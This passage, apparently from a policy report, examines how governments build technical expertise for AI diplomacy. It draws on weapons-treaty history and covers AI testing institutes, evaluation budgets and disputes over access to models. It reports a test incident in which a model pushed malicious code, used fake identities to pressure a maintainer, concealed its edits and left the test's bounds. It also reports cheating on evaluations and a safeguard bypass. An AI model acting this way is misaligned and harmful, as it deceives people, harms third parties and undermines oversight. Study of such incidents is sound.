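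Africa has no designated laboratory, although the OPCW started a British-funded project in 2019 to establish one there. The project has trained chemists from countries including Kenya and Nigeria (OPCW, 2024), and by 2023 most of the laboratories in it had improved their results (OPCW, 2023). The OPCW also pairs laboratories so that their staff can work together. But according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, designation requires specialised infrastructure and long-term investment, which a week-long course cannot supply. After about seven years of help, African governments still depend on laboratories outside Africa if the OPCW needs to test evidence of a chemical attack on their territory.

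The OPCW also offers help that requires less equipment. Its Scientific Advisory Board, which has had 25 members, reviewed published research and questioned chemists at nine designated laboratories to compile advice on how to store samples and how long they remain usable. Governments without such specialists can read this advice.

Each member state must also set up a national authority, an office that collects companies' declarations and makes sure inspections go ahead. OPCW programmes for these offices include courses on declarations, mentoring by other countries' authorities and internships for officials who draft laws. ICCA, the chemical industry's international association, argues that the treaty limits how much capacity-building the OPCW may do, and that some of the organisation's work on chemical safety wrongly implies that the industry is unsafe.

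### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but has no inspections. In 1994 its members agreed to negotiate stronger measures, and from 1995 they worked on a protocol that would have provided for declarations and visits to biological facilities. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept it. The talks collapsed soon afterwards, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

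Drug and biotechnology companies have taken much of the blame. They worried that inspectors would learn their secrets, and they grew warier after a badly handled 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant that the State Department had coordinated. They demanded managed access, and negotiators wrote many protections into the draft. According to FAS, nobody would have had to declare proprietary information. These protections weakened the inspections, and the United States then used that weakness as one of its arguments for rejecting the protocol. According to the Acronym Institute, Cuba's delegation complained that Washington had insisted on softening several clauses and then rejected the text partly for being too soft.

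But the US government had many other reasons. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, lists the main ones. American officials thought the protocol would be a poor verification tool and that a state could use it to appear compliant while developing weapons. They also wanted to protect information about the country's biodefence facilities as well as its companies' secrets. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency also had objections. Earlier administrations had opposed negotiations because they doubted that any international body could verify the ban.

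Biological weapons also posed a harder scientific problem. Dangerous microbes can be grown from a tiny sample, so the treaty could not rely on the kind of tonnage limits that help chemical inspectors choose which plants to visit. A defence of the protocol published by the Arms Control Association accepted that the ban was not verifiable by the American definition, but argued that critics who wanted certain detection had misunderstood the protocol's purpose, which was to make cheating harder and riskier. The United States had accepted imperfect inspections for chemical weapons, so imperfection alone does not explain its decision.

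Winzoski's 2007 thesis, *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, compared the chemical treaty with the biological protocol, using four decades of scientific and trade publications and interviews with people involved. It concluded that chemical companies contributed a great deal to the treaty's success, while drug and biotechnology companies played only a minor part in the American rejection of the protocol. It also found that the growth of biotechnology had split microbiologists into two camps, which left those who favoured arms control with less influence. Industry probably affected the protocol mainly indirectly, by weakening the draft and giving the administration no reason to defend it.

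Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing how to verify it. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) find it hard to avoid concluding that two decades have been wasted. The titles listed in CBW Events' *Documents published in August 2026* (2026) indicate that a working group went through five revisions of a draft report in two weeks that month and still disagreed about verification and money.

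### Was it capture?

A regulator or negotiator is captured when it serves an industry's interests at the expense of the public purpose it is supposed to pursue. The CMA's role in the chemical treaty gave critics some good evidence for a charge of capture. It joined the talks partly to protect its members, and its working group drew on ten large companies. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC* quotes a later statement in which the CMA boasted that "we helped write the provisions". In the same statement, the CMA accepted that most of the new regulation would fall on chemical manufacturers. The wider inspections it proposed would have put some of the burden on foreign competitors.

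The evidence that governments needed the companies' knowledge is stronger. Diplomats could not have worked out alone which equipment revealed a trade secret, or how quickly a pesticide plant could switch to nerve agents. The companies' biggest proposal would have made cheating harder, and governments cut it back. The ban itself stayed complete. Early experience also suggests that secrecy rules did not make inspections useless. The Australian foreign ministry reported in *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* that inspectors had been able to do their job while companies kept their information confidential, though the ministry had promoted the treaty and so had some reason to be positive.

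Negotiators could also check much of what the companies told them, because they had results from governments' own trial inspections and because delegations such as Australia's included chemists who did not work for the industry. The companies' incentives also helped. American chemical manufacturers had stopped making chemical weapons before they began to support a ban, so the treaty regulated their business without outlawing any of their products. AI labs may find it harder to help, because an agreement could restrict the models they sell.

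## What AI expertise do governments employ today?

A few governments now employ people who can check what AI companies tell them, much as chemists funded by Australia and Finland could check what companies told the negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty. In June 2023 the British ministry responsible for AI had one AI researcher, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2024). The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has since passed 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart has had trouble keeping its leaders, and the European Union has given strong powers to a small team.

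### Staff, money and powers

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (by September 2026) | About $15 million (fiscal year 2026); $27 million requested for 2027 | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (August 2026) |
| Main tasks | Test models before and after release, study safeguards, inform governments | Test American and foreign models for security risks, develop standards | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
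| Legal basis | Part of a ministry | Part of a standards agency; a House committee approved a bill to put it into law (June 2026) | The AI Act, with powers to evaluate models and fine companies since 2 August 2026 |
| International role | Advises allied governments; preparing standards for G20 talks (November 2026) | Represents American interests in work on standards | Represents the EU in the network of institutes |

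AISI recruits from the labs it tests. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with that background know how labs build models and where to look for weaknesses, though some may hope to return to industry. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

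CAISI has far less money. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to expand the centre, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the whole 2026 budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI plan. That estimate comes from an advocate, but it is close to what Britain already spends.

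CAISI's position within the government is also unsettled. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). A month earlier, a House committee had approved a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a press report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and referred to the centre by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Testers who work closer to the president may reach policymakers more easily. But other governments cannot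 check unpublished results, and they may suspect the White House of choosing which ones to share.

Other governments have mostly built on organisations they already had. Japan set up its institute inside a public information technology agency in February 2024. Singapore made a university research centre its institute that May, and South Korea opened one within a state-funded electronics laboratory in November. France, India and China each linked several existing organisations in early 2025. In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's annual funding. Australia announced an institute only in November 2025.

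A government can open an AI institute without having much ability to test AI systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assesses how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and on verifying that developers comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. The assessment relied on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it could miss secret government tests or give a country credit for an office that does little.

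### How testers assessed Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills on 23 July. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI planned to test it more fully once the weights were public.

The testers wanted to measure the most each model could do, so they ran the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, because a refusal to attack reveals little about a model's ability to do it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

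One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw for an attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University divided the task into stages. A model might first crash the browser, then read and change its memory, then control what the browser does next. At the last stage, it can run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

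The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into without human help. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. An attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5.

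Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It is more certain that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models, because it trailed them in both tests.

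CAISI also combines results from several tests into one score, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it would succeed about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score was less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

The testers then had to decide what the results implied outside the laboratory. Nobody was defending the simulated network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had ensured there was a route to the target. CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems after someone had given it a way in. A briefing note for diplomats that left out those conditions would make the model sound much more dangerous than the test had shown.

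Scores can also be wrong because a model cheats or a task is faulty. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skills. IFP points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task properly or failed because the task was faulty.

### Why a cheap test can mislead

A model uses tokens as it reasons and tries things out, and testers pay for the computing, so they usually set a limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in early July 2026, shows how much that limit affects the result. The institute gave models larger and larger budgets and recorded which tasks they could solve at each level.

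About 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, were solved only with budgets of 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model it had tested could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. An institute limited to 10 million tokens per attempt might have reported that neither Kimi K3 nor its American rivals could finish the attack.

AISI also estimated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so testing with a low limit also understates progress from one model to the next. Among models released over the previous year, measured progress was about 60% faster with the higher limit.

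The effect does not appear on every kind of task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code to see whether it works. The evidence linking a task's length to the tokens it needs also comes only from hacking and software tasks.

This is a problem for small institutes, because the long tasks they can least afford are often the most important for security. They could still publish their token limit and treat the result as a minimum. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. It has also released free software that stops a test once the estimate is stable enough. This should reduce waste, but it probably cannot replace a few very long attempts.

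Two honest institutes could also reach different conclusions about the same model because one used twenty times as much computing in its tests. If their governments were on opposite sides of a negotiation, each might accuse the other of bias, much as American and Soviet scientists argued over seismic data in 1959. A treaty that restricted models with a particular skill would therefore need to specify how much computing a tester must use before declaring that a model lacks the skill.

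### A test that reached real people

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in late July 2026, AI models acted against real people and organisations on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

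In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

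The institute had made several mistakes. It gave the models open access to the internet so that they could download tools, a risk it had considered acceptable with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It set up some tasks wrongly, so that the model believed there was no legitimate way to solve them. It also did not tell the models to leave real people alone. These errors do not fully explain what happened, because Mythos 5 also broke out of the exercise in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

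Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on the 28th, when data left the system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

AISI said it would stop granting internet access by default and require testers to justify it. It also began introducing monitoring that can block a model during a run, and extra checks that each task has a proper solution. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. AISI also turned the incident into a new evaluation. In simulations, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks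 of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Much of this account comes from AISI itself, which planned an independent review by the research organisation METR. But AISI detected the problem and published its own errors. A smaller institute with the same access to models but no security team might have learned about the attack from its victims. If a victim were a company or ministry in another country, the testers' own diplomats might also have to explain the attack to that country's government.

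### What the institutes share with each other

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China were not among them. Australia and Kenya joined before they had institutes of their own, so membership does not reliably show whether a country can test a model.

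By February 2026 the members were calling their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name also describes the network's work more accurately, because its members mostly compare testing methods.

In a 2025 exercise to test AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. AISI explains that the participants cared more about how to run such tests than about the models' scores, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect the results. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on good practice.

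Some countries share more through separate agreements. Britain and the United States signed one in April 2024 that covers joint tests, access to models and staff exchanges. AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute in May 2026, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation the following month. A country with no such agreement can still use the network's methods on open-weight models. Even AISI depends on voluntary agreements with the labs for early access to closed models, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

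### Do the results reach negotiators?

From the beginning, Britain meant its institute to influence international talks. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute's research would inform policymaking at home and abroad, and lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance".

For example, on 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, which AISI later published (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding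 up development.

Burnham then set out a position for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
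- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute clearly had some influence. Burnham told the MPs that his intervention had come partly from AISI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But he also credited conversations with AI labs and other leaders. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and had decided in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, pointed out that a parliamentary report two weeks earlier had contained many of the same principles. Haas's test of comparing a government's policy before and after the experts' advice therefore gives no clear answer. The letter may have changed the urgency or timing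 of the announcement more than its content.

The passages Burnham read out also contained no test results, only the institute's general judgement about the direction of AI. AISI's work may affect the negotiations more directly when it publishes details of proposed international standards, due before the G20 meets in Miami, because diplomats will then have a technical text to accept or dispute. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, so some of them may judge the British proposal with British help. The summit is not until November 2027, and Barker (2026) warns in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the prime minister's timetable could change dramatically. The British case is so far weak evidence that testers can shape a negotiation, because it involves only one government and the others have yet to respond.

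Governments can also bring technical knowledge into diplomacy through personal connections. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credited her with securing an agreement on AI between Britain and Ukraine. Someone in both posts could explain a test result directly to the prime minister. But the arrangement depended on one person, and when she stepped down, the government had not yet named a new adviser.

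IFP found that US policymakers seldom received expert briefings on advanced AI because the government employed too few experts. The briefings they did receive tended to be "high-level and sanitized". Agencies also had uneven access to AI models, and the one that protects the country's critical infrastructure still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. IFP's cheaper plan for CAISI, at $26 million a year, would fund only a small team to represent the country in international standards bodies.

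Negotiators could use some test results almost immediately. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models could hack about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A diplomat discussing limits on closed models could use that estimate to judge how long the limits would keep a dangerous skill from becoming widely available. Someone would need to explain to the diplomat that the gap had been shrinking and applied only to hacking.

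## Who controls government testers' access to AI models?

Britain's AISI can examine an unreleased American model only if the company that built it agrees, no matter how skilled AISI's staff are. In 2026 the US government twice limited what companies could agree to. In June it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days. Later it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The press revealed that request in September and reported in October that the White House had dropped it.

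### The June export ban

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend software and networks, under a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for every customer.

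Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. If so, getting around the safeguards gave an attacker very little extra help. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and foreign governments could not easily check it because the order presumably shut out their testers too.

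Lawyers questioned whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and it had advised companies three times since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that one of the rules cited in the order concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China. The order, however, applied to foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

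On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

The European Union had been waiting longer than most for access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. When the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had already released a newer version.

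### How Britain lost its access and got it back

The newer version, Mythos 5.1, was released on 1 September to approved American organisations only. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), following a Financial Times report, described this release as the first for which Anthropic had bypassed AISI. Britain's Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company. It replied that AISI was still working closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

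On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold back their new models. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official answered, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

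The American reason makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and the first country to use it can repair its systems before others start looking. It is less clear why a close ally's test laboratory should have to wait with everybody else. AISI's July tests, in which models had attacked real people and organisations, would have given the White House a more specific reason, but the official did not mention them in the reported comments.

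Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes him as saying that any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "is unserious".

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied the Americans. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that they had changed their minds and that AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan does not seem to have promised to keep quiet in return, since Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that he was preparing a speech for the next day warning that the labs could not be left to regulate themselves.

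Nobody has published the request, and nobody outside the governments and companies seems to know when the White House made it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report and, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), gave no reason. The American request is a simpler explanation than retaliation for the embarrassing account AISI had recently published of how the previous Mythos behaved. Retaliation is possible, but there is no evidence of it.

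The official's statement about "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. American reviewers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these launches but could not get either company to confirm it.

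The terms of the reversal are also unclear. Neither the labs nor Trump's representatives replied immediately when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The length of the interruption depends on the start date used. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts it at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it lasted at least 40 days for Mythos 5.1.

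### Four ways to get access

Governments can get access to a model through a voluntary agreement, their authority over a company based in their country, or a law that applies to foreign companies, or by downloading the weights if the developer has published them.

| Basis | Who uses it | What testers can do | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | United Kingdom | Examine closed models and their safeguards before release | The lab, or the lab's own government |
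| Agreement with the home government | United States | The same, and sometimes use the lab's staff and computing | In theory, the lab |
| Legal power | European Union | Demand access to models on the European market | A lab that keeps a model off that market, or a conflicting American order |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough compute | Run, alter and retest a model without permission | Nobody, once the weights are public |

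Voluntary agreements worked well for Britain for almost three years. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that only the United States had the same access. He would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thinks the system has a basic flaw because an institute that has to wait for labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

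A British law requiring access would help against a reluctant company, but less against the US government. If Britain required a lab to hand over a model and American export rules forbade it, the lab could obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would involve the government that can block access, but the US administration reversed itself twice between June and October and might not keep it.

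Expertise may still have helped Britain to recover its access. AISI finds weaknesses that the labs want to know about, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, so the Americans lose useful testing when they exclude it. Britain got its access back within six weeks of the Mythos 5.1 launch, whereas the EU waited about three months for access to an older model. But Britain also regulates AI more lightly than the EU and is closer to Washington on security, so AISI's skill may have mattered little.

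### When the home government asks

CAISI's access also rests on voluntary agreements. It made the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and has since renegotiated them. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. On 2 June an executive order called on companies to submit new models for testing 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly asked for 90 days, but companies lobbied against it.

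The order promised that this process would not become a licensing system. But later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

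By July the government was reportedly also deciding which organisations could use the two companies' most restricted models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reports that the White House called the arrangement voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed. In August officials settled a framework for testing models' hacking skills before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) explains that the framework applies only to closed models. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

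A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product for 18 days has a good reason to give testers access voluntarily. When the June ban ended, Anthropic promised American testers earlier access to its most important models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, and a "significant compute allocation". Britain could not have obtained those promises in the same way, because it has no power to switch off an American company's product worldwide. CAISI can therefore have more secure access than AISI even with fewer resources.

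### What European law can demand

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents do not show whether the company complies with the Act, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require the company to provide access through its normal interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse.

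This power suits an investigation better than a test before launch. The Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would probably have struggled to demand a copy in September. The EU got access to Mythos 5 through months of talks, and the testers were at ENISA, not in the Commission unit that evaluates models under the Act.

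The Commission has leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe because it can threaten to exclude them from the market, but it has much less leverage over Washington. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order, an American lab would again have to choose which government to obey, and its own could do it more damage. The Act could still help the Commission establish what a model does once Europeans are using it, which a government negotiating safety rules would also need to know.

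### What open models can and cannot replace

A government that loses access to closed models can test open ones. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had put the gap at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

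If the July estimate holds, a government that could not test Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 would get an open model with similar hacking skills between January and April 2027. One early result suggests a shorter wait. In April, an early version of Mythos became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed the attack about three months later, but it succeeded only once, which is not enough to show whether the two models are equally good.

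A six-month delay might be acceptable to diplomats working on a treaty that may take years, because they could still learn what kinds of attack to expect and whether a proposed test works. But the answer would come too late during a crisis, or when a government has to decide whether to let banks and hospitals use a new model.

Testers also learn very little about a closed model's safeguards from studying open models. Fable 5, for example, relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic runs them on its own service, so testers can't find out whether they work by studying Kimi K3. Testers also can't assume that two equally capable models will behave alike. AISI had to test Mythos 5 to learn how the model might treat real people. The gap could also widen if the companies behind the best open models stopped publishing them.

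Open models are better to work with in other ways. Testers can read a model's internal activity, remove its safeguards and repeat a test as often as their budget allows. They can publish the results without asking permission, and a government that doubts the results can run the same test on the same weights. In a negotiation, a result the other side can reproduce may be more persuasive than a newer one it has to take on trust. Governments also have a practical reason to study open models, because the American review process does not cover them.

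### Testers who come from the labs

Governments also depend on labs for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing first-rate technical staff into government despite paying less than the private sector. Those it hires from labs may still have friends there.

Officials also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. These moves don't prove that anyone softened a test, but an official who expects a job offer from a lab has a reason to avoid offending it, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect the effect in a technical report.

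Working at a lab does not necessarily make people loyal to it. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. After leaving the institute, he told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

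AISI has also published findings that reflect badly on a lab. On 23 October, twelve days after news that its access had been restored, it released *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which examined how Mythos 5's failure to stay within its limits had contributed to the July attacks. This is moderately good evidence of independence. AISI had already admitted its own mistakes and had something to gain by showing that the model was partly responsible, but it was also criticising a company that had left it out of a test the previous month.

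Gifts of computing and tools create a different kind of dependence. CAISI's small budget leaves little for computing, so it can hardly turn down Anthropic's offer to provide some. Anthropic has also promised to contribute evaluations and tools that the government could use across the industry. Anthropic's competitors might then face tests designed by a rival, and Anthropic's engineers would know in advance what the examiners were looking for.

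A government can reduce this problem by having its own money and tools. AISI has access to public computing and wrote its own testing software, Inspect, which it gives away. Several other national institutes and some US evaluators use it. A small institute can start with Inspect and an open-weight model without asking a lab for anything, though its staff will still have to decide which tests to run.

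Publishing test results independently also matters. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well be right, but a foreign government reading the announcement was getting their assessment from the company whose safeguards they had tested.

The best argument for hiring testers from labs is that inexperienced testers can also favour the labs. Testers who do not know how to get the best performance out of a model will underestimate what it can do and may clear a dangerous one. A ministry that refused to hire anyone from a lab would therefore probably introduce more bias than it avoided.

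A government testing institute could recruit from several competing labs, as the ozone treaty's technology panel recruited engineers from firms with different interests. It could keep staff away from tests of their former employer's models for a year or two, and make them wait before taking a job at a lab they had tested. But people who had already accepted lower pay to join the institute would then have to give up some of their future job choices as well. A small institute might also have to bar its only expert on a particular lab's models from testing them.

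## Do governments defer to labs and powerful states in AI talks?

A government that depends on a lab or the lab's home country for access to models can still refuse what either wants in a negotiation. Since 2023, governments have sometimes given way in AI talks and sometimes held firm. When they gave way, they often understood the issue well enough but could not stop a more powerful party from staying out of the agreement.

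### Three signs of deference

An outsider can look for three signs that a government has deferred to someone else's claims or wording:

- the final text repeats a number, definition or phrase that a lab or powerful state proposed;
- a government drops a position after an objection that nobody on its side checked;
- the case for a clause relies on a claim that the government could not test.

Each sign can have another explanation. The government may share the other party's interests, for example because it has its own labs to protect. It may rely on the other party for its defence and not want to quarrel over a clause. It may also depend on the other party's products. RAND, a think tank cited by Third World Network, estimated that American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%.

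One way to separate these explanations is to imagine that the delegation had a perfect test. It lacked knowledge if the result could have persuaded it to hold its position, and leverage if it would have yielded anyway. Nobody can run this experiment, but it helps to ask whether the dispute depended on a technical fact and whether governments with more experts did better.

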